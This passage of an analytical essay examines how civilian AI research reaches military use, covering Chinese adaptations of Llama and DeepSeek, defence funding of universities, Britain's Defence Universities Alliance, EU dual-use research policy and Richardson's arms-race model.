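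Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised, but by then it had no practical way to take the model back. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted in a commentary on ChatBIT that such bans are hard to enforce. In a separate paper, two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft. American companies have also adapted Llama models, including Scale AI, whose Defense Llama is a command and targeting aid. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) list both Defense Llama and ChatBIT as demonstrated but not deployed.

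Chinese military buyers have since turned to Chinese models, above all those of DeepSeek, a company that also releases its weights. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of military procurement documents for tools built on DeepSeek, all from a six-month period. Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders that year, according to Taiwan News, and only one that named Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Decoder. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind the higher figure. Both figures are very small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the procurement platform posts every day.

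In March 2025 a Chinese military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would integrate DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another request concerned propaganda and psychological attack. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reported that one contractor claims to have supplied the military with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing openly available intelligence. Most of this evidence shows what the Chinese military wants or what suppliers claim to have sold it, and it doesn't establish that any fielded weapon depends on DeepSeek.

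The switch from Llama to DeepSeek is some evidence of how much difference Llama's release made. Within about a year of the ChatBIT paper, the Chinese military could use a strong domestic model. If Meta had never released Llama, ChatBIT would have needed a different starting point, but the later tools might have arrived at about the same time. However, DeepSeek's first language models largely followed Llama's published design, so DeepSeek might also have been slower without Llama, though nobody knows by how much.

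### Where the path breaks

Downloading a method is easy, but an army then needs data to train it on. A detector trained on everyday street photographs will not reliably recognise a camouflaged vehicle seen from above, so someone has to collect and label military images. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) would rather governments regulated military datasets than general civilian models, which makes sense if the data are harder to replace than the code.

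The software also has to run inside the weapon. Fast processors need power, cooling and protection from vibration, and a small drone has little room for any of them. Some Chinese military researchers argue that the efficiency of DeepSeek's language models suits them to drones, but experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy judged the R1 model far too large for small autonomous platforms, according to Cheung and Lau.

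Testing is another obstacle. If Hambling is right about the Lancet, its makers put target-locking software into combat and had to remove it within months. Chinese evaluations of DeepSeek used samples too small to give much statistical confidence. In those evaluations, another DeepSeek model, V3, sometimes suggested dangerous tactics, including assigning targets too aggressively.

Varied training data may not prevent the failures in unfamiliar terrain that Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) warn about. A weapon's makers might train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Tuning it to do well in those tests can make it worse in the tropics, even though its training included them. Enemies also try to deceive the software. Ukrainian decoys of rocket launchers and radars have fooled human drone operators, and image-recognition software has proved even easier to fool. The drone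 in Zaporizhzhia apparently failed at the simpler task of getting round a building near the gas station, and exploded before reaching its intended target, according to The Insider.

Some of these obstacles are more lasting than others. In early 2024 Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, doubted that onboard AI would spread in Ukraine, because both sides preferred to buy large numbers of cheap drones. Two years later investigators were finding AI computers worth a few hundred dollars in Russian drones, so cost is now a weaker barrier. Poor reliability is still a barrier, but armies differ in how much reliability they demand. Kott remarked that in a war for survival "20 percent is good enough". An unreliable weapon may therefore enter service, and some of its mistakes would harm civilians.

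CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the usual result as partial autonomy, in which AI recognises targets, tracks them or guides the last stretch of a flight, while people do the rest. Civilian methods have reached the battlefield, but mostly as components of weapons that still depend on an operator.

### How much still comes from universities

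Universities contributed a great deal to detection, tracking and swarming, but companies now build most of the leading AI models. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from about 60 per cent the year before. It found that universities still produced the largest share of the most cited research. Companies made all the models in the Chinese cases above (Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen) and the computers in the Lancet and the Molniya.

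The balance between companies and universities is more even in computer vision. Trinity College Dublin lists the institutions whose papers in the Kalluri study contributed most to surveillance. Microsoft comes first, followed by four universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The study's papers end in 2020, so the ranking is weak evidence of the current balance.

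More recent Chinese procurement data show who supplies an army directly. Among organisations that won at least two AI contracts, universities and other research institutions won 423, compared with 764 for companies that did not report state ownership. The research institutions' contracts totalled $43.4 million, compared with $100.8 million for those companies and $242.9 million for state-owned companies. The research institutions' total is probably too low, because more than a third of their notices gave no price. The figures still suggest that universities are important suppliers but not the main ones.

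Companies also build complete weapons around these methods. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian forces are attacking Russian supply trucks with the Hornet, a $5,000 drone with semi-autonomous targeting. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Commercial AI can also help with the engineering. According to DroneXL, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a freelance Russian team had used the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, to write software for a swarm of attack drones that chooses targets, including people, with no human veto. Such a team may not need to read the original papers on detection or flocking, because a commercial model trained on published research can help write the code.

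All this strengthens the objection that others would supply the methods anyway. Universities are harder to replace where the work is new and armies cannot yet buy it as a product, as with some of the swarm and navigation prototypes in the Chinese contracts. In those cases the army pays the university to do the work rather than waiting for a useful paper to appear.

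## How defence money, recruitment and state direction draw on universities

Besides using published research, a defence ministry can fund the research it wants, hire people who know how to do it, or persuade whole universities to adopt defence as an aim. Funding is the easiest of these to trace because it appears in budgets.

### What the Pentagon's research categories allow

The US Department of Defense sorts research by how close it is to a weapon. Basic research (budget code 6.1) is done to understand something, without a particular product in mind. Applied research (6.2) addresses a known military need. Advanced technology development (6.3) involves building components and prototypes and testing them in the field or in a realistic simulation. Higher codes cover the engineering of weapons that the armed forces intend to buy, and companies do most of that work.

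A grant to study how neural networks learn from very few examples would count as basic research. Making a vehicle detector work on blurred infrared images would be applied research, and flying that detector on a drone over a test range would be advanced development.

The code largely determines whether a university can publish. Under NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of "fundamental research" remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government is supposed to classify any work it needs to keep secret. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, instructed officials to treat all basic research as fundamental, along with applied research done on a university campus. Exceptions were to be rare, for instance where applied research would probably reveal how well a military system performs. Researchers on fundamental projects can normally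 publish without asking permission and employ students of any nationality. Contracts for advanced development usually require the Pentagon's approval before publication, and export rules may keep foreign students out of the laboratory.

The military money that academics find easiest to accept poses a problem for anyone worried about an arms race, because it pays for papers that Chinese and Russian engineers can also read. It gives the United States a small lead at most and may improve everyone's weapons. Restricted research spreads methods less but gives one side more of an advantage.

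American universities spent roughly $9 billion of Pentagon money on research in fiscal year 2023, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey. That was about 8 per cent of their total research spending, though the share is much larger in computer science and electrical engineering. More than $1 billion of the Pentagon money went to the Applied Physics Laboratory, which Johns Hopkins University runs separately from its teaching campus. The Pentagon has lately budgeted $2 billion to $3 billion a year for basic research, about half of which goes to universities. Most of its money at universities therefore pays for work that the Pentagon classifies as more applied.

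### The driverless-vehicle contests of 2004 to 2007

A ministry can also offer a prize. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, did this after Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry, a converted military Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after just over seven miles.

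DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in just under seven hours. *Stanley: The Robot that Won the DARPA Grand Challenge* (2006), by Sebastian Thrun and colleagues, describes how it worked. Lasers on the roof measured the shape of the ground, but only for about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for driving fast. A camera could see much further but could not measure height. The software therefore took the patch the lasers had found to be flat, learned what it looked like in the camera image, and searched for similar ground further along. It kept relearning as the desert changed colour, and nobody had to label pictures of the road by hand.

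For the final contest, in November 2007, DARPA built a course of streets on a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon won, with Stanford second.

The methods and the people soon moved into civilian industry. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Thrun and hired Chris Urmson, who had led the technical work on Carnegie Mellon's winning car. The project later became Waymo. David Hall, whose firm Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the first race and then built a spinning laser scanner. Five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one, and it became standard equipment on civilian test cars.

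The army got much less from the contests at first, and missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin. By then companies were spending far more on driverless vehicles than DARPA ever had. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded nearly $50 million to Kodiak Robotics, a maker of self-driving lorries, to adapt its software for army vehicles. Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, had worked on Google's project. The army was now buying from a civilian industry that military money had helped to create about fifteen years earlier.

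DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles support the view that military demand comes before research, at least in that field. DARPA had been paying Carnegie Mellon to work on such vehicles since the 1980s. But the research did not depend on DARPA alone. In 1995 Ernst Dickmanns, a professor at the German armed forces' university in Munich, sent a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark. It steered itself for most of the journey, at times faster than 170 kilometres an hour. A civilian European research programme with the car industry had supported the work. Without the American contests, self-driving cars would probably have come later, but very likely they would still have come.

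### Whether military money adds to research or redirects it

Military money could increase the total amount of research, or it could draw researchers away from other subjects. Economists have measured the first effect better than the second.

The best-known study, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025) by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when the government pays for some of it. The data cover 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and a separate set of French firms. Governments may favour industries that are growing anyway, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The economists therefore combined changes in each country's defence research budget, which tend to follow wars and threats, with the share each industry usually receives. After the attacks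 of September 2001, for example, American defence research spending rose sharply, and aerospace gained much more than most industries for reasons unrelated to its commercial prospects.

They found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies increased their own research spending by about 5 per cent. If a government funded $100 million of research in an industry whose firms spent $400 million of their own, an extra $10 million from the government would lead the firms to spend about $20 million more. Employment of researchers also rose, so the money did not simply raise salaries. The funding had a small effect on productivity.

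Private research in the same industry also tended to rise in other countries. Research can therefore grow in several countries at once without any government responding to a rival, and an analyst who saw only the totals might mistake that growth for an arms race. However, the countries in the study were mostly allies, so the finding may not apply to the United States and China.

The study covers research in companies rather than universities, and it measures the amount of research but not its subject. It also assumes that changes in defence budgets affect an industry's research only through the funding they provide. That assumption would fail if, for example, a war also increased private demand for the same technology.

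In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and colleagues studied US Air Force grants to small firms. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specifies the technology it wants. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms proposed their own ideas. The researchers compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and later military contracts, but winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. So the Air Force seems to have got more out of firms when it directed them less. If the same is true of universities, a defence ministry can benefit from research without telling anyone what to study, and researchers may not notice much pressure.

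Historians have argued for decades over how military money affects the direction of research. In 1987 Paul Forman claimed that it had turned American physics after the Second World War towards devices and techniques that the armed forces wanted, while physicists still believed that they chose their own research. Daniel Kevles replied that there was no undistorted physics to compare with the real one, and that physicists had helped to design the military programmes. As with any claim about what would have happened otherwise, the dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what the physicists would have done with civilian money.

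Evidence from medicine suggests that established scientists are hard to redirect. Kyle Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), found that when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics, it took a great deal of money to get researchers to change topic even slightly. A computer scientist who can easily move from analysing street scenes to analysing aerial pictures may be cheaper to persuade. But if the finding does apply to computer science, defence money probably changes the field mainly by determining which laboratories grow and what their doctoral students learn.

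### Recruitment and spin-out companies

Governments pay directly for students to gain skills that they take with them when they leave university. The Pentagon's SMART scholarships cover tuition and living costs for science students, who must then work for the department for about as long as it supported them. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence is putting £80 million into 2,500 student places at 24 universities and colleges. The UK government's *24 universities and colleges awarded investment to boost student places* adds that some of the money will go towards new teaching buildings.

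Recruitment is harder to restrict than a research contract. A university can refuse to build a targeting system, but it can hardly stop a graduate who understands object detection from joining a company that builds one. A general course in computer vision prepares students for both civilian and military work, so a special defence course may add few people who could not already do the job.

Researchers can also leave together and found a company. Adam Bry and Abraham Bachrach, co-founders of the American drone maker Skydio, were graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a group that worked on flight without satellite navigation. The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of that work. In 2012 the group had a small plane fly itself through an underground car park, using a laser scanner and motion sensors to track its position among the pillars.

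Bry and Bachrach founded Skydio with a partner in 2014. Its first product, the R1 drone, came out in 2018, cost about $2,500 and was for people who wanted to film themselves cycling or skiing. It recognised and followed its owner, using its cameras to avoid trees. In 2022 the US Army chose Skydio to supply small reconnaissance drones under a contract worth up to $99.8 million over five years. The company stopped selling to consumers in 2023.

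Within about a decade, research with some naval funding led to a civilian toy and then to army equipment. Skydio's earlier drones performed badly in Ukraine, where Russian jamming interfered with them, as Bry admitted to The Wall Street Journal in 2024. The drones are used for surveillance rather than attack, so this is a route from a university to an army but not to an autonomous weapon. Still, an attack drone could use the same ability to follow a moving person while avoiding obstacles.

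MIT could have attached conditions to a patent it licensed, but could not have controlled what its former students built from their own expertise. In a spin-out, founders and investors who need revenue decide whether to take military customers, rather than a university that has to answer to students and staff.

### Britain's Defence Universities Alliance

The British government now wants institutional commitments from universities as well as individual contracts. It announced a Defence Universities Alliance in its September 2025 defence industrial strategy, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). The defence minister Luke Pollard launched it at the University of Manchester on 13 July 2026, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Universities join new UK ‘defence alliance’ to boost research* (2026). The ministry had planned for up to 20 founding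 members but chose 35 from almost 100 applicants. The Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026) lists Oxford, Edinburgh, Manchester and University College London (UCL) among those chosen.

The Ministry of Defence wants more defence research, more graduates in defence careers, and closer cooperation between universities, government and industry. Its *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the alliance will "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security" and bring universities into "the defence industrial base".

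Members agree to the terms of the ministry's charter, *The Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026). They promise to "actively" expand research in fields relevant to defence, to publicise their defence work and explain why supporting defence matters, and to let arms companies and the armed forces attend careers events. Careers advice must remain impartial and balanced. Members must also meet a basic standard of research security, which covers protecting their work from hostile states. In return the ministry offers guidance on what it needs, introductions to industry, better access to ministers and a chance to influence defence policy.

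The alliance has no money of its own, but the Ministry of Defence does not rule out later funding that only members could get, or that they could get more easily. According to the charter, the ministry is also working with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of civilian research in Britain, so that UKRI's money "provides greater support to Defence aims and objectives". This may prove more important because, if the ministry succeeds, defence priorities could influence researchers who have never applied for a military grant.

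The ministry's *Defence Universities Alliance Membership Application Guidance* (2026) allocated a third of the score each to research, to skills and careers, and to promotion and collaboration. Applicants earned credit for planning to increase their support for defence and for committing to be more public about it. They also had to list their defence-related research from the last three years and label each project as basic research, applied research or experimental development. The ministry promised to treat this information as commercially sensitive. Almost 100 universities applied, so it must now know unusually well what research each can do, including those it turned down.

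The ministry argues in *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance* that Britain faces "a new era of threat" and must innovate "at a wartime pace". Pollard adds that the alliance will boost research, skills and defence expertise across the country. Separately, the defence research and development budget is growing, and the government expects to spend over £2 billion in 2026–27, according to Wonkhe's *The Defence Universities Alliance opens for business*. Membership of the alliance is voluntary, and a university can leave at any time without penalty. Michael Spence, the provost of UCL, defends joining on grounds of academic freedom, arguing that researchers who want to work on security should have the same opportunities as anyone else. *The Time Machine* (2026), an article in the UCL student magazine The Cheese Grater, also cites an assurance that membership will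 not override the ethical review of individual projects.

Some supporters want to go further. In *Britain’s Defence Industrial Strategy Has a University-Shaped Gap*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Tom Smith argues that universities should do more than supply graduates and research, and should become part of the machinery of defence industrial policy.

Quakers in Britain and Campaign Against Arms Trade were among the groups that endorsed Demilitarise Education's *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) in May, before the alliance's members were known. After the launch, union branches at Cardiff and Swansea passed motions against their universities' membership, as Mansfield (2026) reported in *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance*. In its October article *Defence Universities Alliance*, Demilitarise Education objects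 that members will turn research away from social and environmental problems, steer graduates into the arms trade and make military expansion seem normal. It mentions autonomous weapons as one possible result.

The campaigners overstate some of this. They write that members must raise awareness of the alliance, but the charter requires members to publicise their own defence work. The charter also does not oblige anyone to cut other research, although staff and laboratories are limited, so growth in one field can easily mean less work in another. The campaigners' worry about pressure on universities is better supported. The charter mentions academic freedom only in a clause about resisting foreign interference, and offers no protection against pressure from the ministry. The ministry can also end the membership of a university whose behaviour goes against the alliance's aims.

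In RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, doctoral student Meghan Udale accepts the case for closer links but shares some of the campaigners' concerns. She points out that universities want to publish while armed forces want to keep secrets, so the alliance will need rules for handling the conflict. She also fears that large arms companies will end up with the inventions and graduates that public money has paid for.

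The charter has little immediate effect on autonomous weapons, because it neither commits universities to any weapons project nor rules any out. Universities outside the alliance can still take military contracts. One of them, Imperial College London, applied to join but the ministry rejected it, as Carrillo (2026) reported in *Imperial was rejected from the Defence Universities Alliance. We don’t know why*. Membership is therefore a poor guide to which universities do most for the armed forces, but the number of applicants does show that few British universities now want to avoid public association with defence.

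### The European Union's civilian-only programme

The European Union took the opposite approach for decades. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027 and was set up to pay only for projects with civilian applications. The separate and much smaller European Defence Fund pays for military research. Officials call the restriction on Horizon Europe a "civil clause", although it binds a funding programme rather than an institution, as the clauses adopted by some universities do.

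The restriction on the EU's Horizon research money applied to a project's purpose, so it kept the money from paying for weapons directly but did not prevent anyone from adapting the research afterwards. A university could use Horizon money to develop drones that find survivors after an earthquake, and an arms company could read the results and use them to find soldiers.

The EU has now loosened even that restriction. In 2025 its member governments proposed an exception to the clause, according to SwissCore's *From dual use innovation to research security*. That December the Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, approved a law changing Horizon Europe and four other programmes to encourage defence investment, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus for defence’* (2025). The Parliament's summary of the law describes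 the change as controlled support for civilian applications with military potential. The money will go mainly through the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which finances start-ups and other small companies. Companies founded by university researchers could be main recipients, though university laboratories are not.

In June 2026 the EU followed this with a €100 million call for defence companies that want to grow (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026).

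The larger change would come with the next programme, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), dated 24 June, sets out member governments' negotiating position and makes "dual-use by design" one of the principles for the whole programme. The European University Association (EUA), which represents universities, points out that there would still be calls specifically for dual-use technology, but other parts of the programme could also pay for such work. It would prefer to confine dual-use research to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. ERA Portal Austria (2026), an Austrian information service on European research, describes the governments' text as supporting dual-use applications and "limited" defence-related ones. The governments have not proposed to turn the programme into a military one.

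None of this is final, because the Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a law. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that the Parliament's research committee adopted its own position on 10 November 2026 and asked for a budget of €200 billion, €25 billion more than the European Commission had suggested.

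If the governments' version is adopted, researchers will find it harder to tell from a grant's source whether anyone expects a military use. Today a European computer scientist who wants to avoid defence work can treat Horizon funding as a fairly safe choice. From 2028 that scientist might have to check the terms of each call and the other partners in the project. Japanese scientists have a clearer choice because their defence ministry has offered university grants through a separate fund since 2015.

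### Military-civil fusion in China

China's government has the most ambitious stated goals. Its policy of military-civil fusion aims to join civilian and military research, industry and talent. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and became head of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. The government wants the armed forces to benefit from civilian advances in fields such as AI, and civilian companies to benefit from military research.

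Many of the links with universities are older than the policy. Seven universities, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, grew out of the defence industry and still belong to the ministry responsible for it. Analysts call them the Seven Sons of National Defence. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, estimated in *The China Defence Universities Tracker* (2019) that nearly 30 per cent of the Seven Sons' graduates who found work went into the defence sector. The state agency for defence science also supervises dozens of ordinary universities jointly with other authorities, under agreements that can bring them money for defence laboratories and the security credentials they need for secret work.

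In *Leviathan Wakes* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, then an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, counted 48 universities involved in Chinese projects to develop undersea vehicles. A navy can use such vehicles to hunt submarines or lay mines. Because radio barely works under water, they have to act without constant instructions, as a drone must when its signals are jammed.

The number of universities involved shows how widely the work is spread better than how much each one contributed, since a university that designed a battery counts the same as one that designed a whole vehicle. Participation does not prove that researchers intended a weapon, because oceanographers and oil companies also use undersea vehicles. A large number of universities can mean either that the state has mobilised its scientists effectively or that it has spread its money thinly over many small, overlapping projects.

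In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that the strategy was largely an aspiration, which the Chinese leadership promoted because the barriers between civilian and military organisations were so high. State arms companies protected their contracts, private firms struggled to get the necessary licences, and Chinese officials themselves complained of slow progress. Kania and Laskai also noted that the policy partly imitated the United States, which had long drawn on universities and commercial technology. They were challenging the account given by American officials, who have sometimes described military-civil fusion as though it were already complete. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told an audience in California that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military.

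They thought the policy could do harm. The party can put more pressure on a Chinese university than an American government can on an American one, and a professor in China would find it much harder to protest in public. But pressure does not guarantee that a laboratory and an army will cooperate when they have different incentives and little experience of working together.

Universities and private companies won a good share of the Chinese military's published AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, so the barriers were lower by then than Kania and Laskai's account might suggest. But the military still advertised for suppliers and paid them, which it would hardly need to do if every laboratory in the country had to hand over its work.

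## Whether new military AI produces an arms race

In an arms race, each side builds faster because the other does. Governments in Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing all want more defence work from their universities, but that alone does not show that any of them is racing another. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical description of how such a race could happen.

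### Richardson's model

Richardson imagined two rival countries with arms x and y, which he measured by their military budgets. Two equations give the rate at which each side's arms change:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky means that the first country builds faster the more arms its rival has, and k is the strength of that reaction. The term −ax means that the country builds more slowly the more arms it already has, because they use up money that could buy more. The term g covers everything else, including old grievances, ambition and the need to replace worn-out equipment. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

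If the first country adds one unit of arms, the second eventually adds l/b in response, and the first then adds a further (k/a) × (l/b). If that product is below one, which means ab exceeds kl, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the build-up settles. Otherwise the build-up never settles.

If two identical countries have the invented values a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10, each side's arms (x) grow by 10 − 0.2x a year and stop growing at g/(a − k) = 50. If both react a little more strongly, with k = 0.4, they stop at 100. At k = 0.5, the reaction exactly cancels the restraining effect of cost, and both countries add 10 units every year forever. If they ignored each other (k = 0), both would stop at 20. A build-up that ends can therefore still be an arms race, since 30 of the 50 units in the first case come from the rivalry.

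Research that both countries can use might affect any of these terms. A new kind of weapon may be worth having whatever the rival does, which raises g. Better software on cheaper processors reduces a, the restraining effect of cost. If research makes a rival's weapons more alarming or harder to judge, both sides may react more sharply, which raises k. The table shows the effect of changing each term by a fifth from its value in the first example.

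| Change in both countries | Level if they ignored each other | Level when they react |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 |
| Other motives a fifth stronger (g = 12) | 24 | 60 |
| Reactions a fifth sharper (k = 0.36) | 20 | 71 |
| Drag of cost a fifth lower (a = 0.4) | 25 | 100 |

Lower costs have the largest effect. This does not depend on the invented numbers, because a build-up between identical countries settles only if a is larger than k. Lower costs raise the level by a quarter if the countries ignore each other, but double it if they react to each other.

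Research that only one side can use still affects both. If g rises to 12 in the first country alone, that country settles at about 56 and its rival at about 54.

Nobody can measure these coefficients for real countries with much confidence, and governments do not react mechanically. Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The model is useful mainly because it separates things that the phrase "fuelling an arms race" combines.

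### The security dilemma

Richardson's equations include each state's reaction to the other's arms, but not the reason for it. Political scientists usually explain the reaction with the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. In the standard account, which Robert Jervis gave in 1978, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A country might buy ten thousand drones to defend its coast. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the drones will stay there, so it buys drones too, and the first country may end up less safe than before.

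Making a rival less secure may deter an attack, so it is not always a mistake. According to Jervis, the security dilemma is mildest when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking.

Software makes it harder to tell what a weapon can do. A satellite can photograph ships and missile silos, but if two drones look identical, one may need a pilot for every strike while the other selects its own targets. A software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Inspectors would have to read the code and then make sure the army would run the same code in a war. A cautious government may therefore prepare for the most capable version its rival could have.

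Uncertainty can also weaken a reaction, because a government that doubts its rival's boasts may do nothing. So software could raise or lower k, though fear of being surprised probably makes a rise more likely.

### Scharre's case that this is not an arms race

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in 2021 that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He used the definition that political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979: abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by competition between them. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes as much as 25 per cent.

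Scharre accepted that the United States and China were rivals of roughly comparable strength. But one estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He added that AI is a general technology like electricity rather than a weapon, and that most private investment in it is unrelated to war.

Scharre's point about electricity is weaker for autonomous weapons because, unlike electricity, they are weapons. The spending test also depends on what one measures. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, one of his examples of a true arms race, was mainly about battleships, so rapid growth in one class of weapon may be enough to count as one.

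Not all of his colleagues have agreed. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted multiple AI arms races, involving many countries and sometimes armed groups, instead of a single contest between the United States and China. The disagreement is partly about the word "race", since both sides expected states to compete.

Scharre considers the competition dangerous even if it is not an arms race. He worries, among other things, that if one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its rivals may feel compelled to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes, but a regulator can halt trading for a few minutes, while nobody has the power to halt two armies.

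He also fears that armies will skip tests. The programme developing the American V-22 Osprey aircraft was under pressure to stay on schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme was not racing a rival, so a real race could make such shortcuts more common.

### American spending since 2021

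American spending has changed a great deal since Scharre wrote. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also asked for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass budget measures by a simple majority. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

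The $53.6 billion is equal to about 5 per cent of the main defence budget request. It cannot be compared directly with Scharre's 0.7 per cent, because his figure was for AI research and development, while this one covers drones of all kinds, many of which people fly. The $53.6 billion also includes $14.4 billion for defence against drones and $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", meaning machines that work together. That is less than half a per cent of the main request, though the Pentagon pays for other AI work elsewhere in its budget.

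Some of the drone money may also come from cuts to other weapons. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if Congress refused the extra funds (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). An army that gives up tanks to buy drones is modernising, which is not racing under Wallace's test.

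Total military spending is now closer to meeting his test. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, which the committee calls the largest annual sum in American history, adjusted for inflation. The 2026 act provided roughly $840 billion, but Congress had also given the Pentagon one-off money outside that act, so the true increase is smaller. The committee points out that the 2027 budget would be only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. It cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for the spending, but also low stocks of munitions after American operations in 2026.

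Wallace's definition requires at least two countries to be increasing their spending abnormally. China's official military budget has recently grown by about 7 per cent a year, which is above his normal range but below his threshold. Foreign estimates of China's real spending are higher than the official figures, but they differ from one another.

Even growth above the threshold would not show that a race was out of control. Suppose the two countries in the invented example have settled at 50, and k then rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Their arms at first grow by 10 per cent a year, just reaching Wallace's threshold, then more slowly as they approach 100. An observer with only a year or two of data could not distinguish this from a race with no end.

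### What became of Replicator

Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in August 2023, is better evidence of motive than the budget totals, because the officials who started it have explained their reasons. They planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon calls such systems "attritable", meaning that it can accept losing them. The programme had about $500 million for its first two fiscal years, and the Pentagon requested another $500 million for the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

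Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said Replicator would help to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In their history of the programme, *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) repeat that its urgency came from the growth of China's military. This is good evidence of a reaction to a rival. But they also thought the Pentagon was too slow at buying any new technology, and hoped that one quick success would help to change its habits.

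When the two years ended in August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to a former defence official. Hicks and Sherman cite a former military official who had left that summer and also put the number in the hundreds, but said that thousands more were on contract. The exact number is classified. The Pentagon later told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole programme to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes this as the end of Replicator, whereas Hicks and Sherman insist that its approach and funding survive. They have an obvious interest in Replicator's reputation, but funding for similar weapons has certainly grown.

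Replicator shows that a government can want to race and still move slowly. Hicks and Sherman blame late budgets from Congress, rules against starting programmes mid-year, and officers attached to crewed aircraft. When they chose drones in 2023, they judged that enough suitable systems were nearly ready, so a lack of new research did not hold the programme up.

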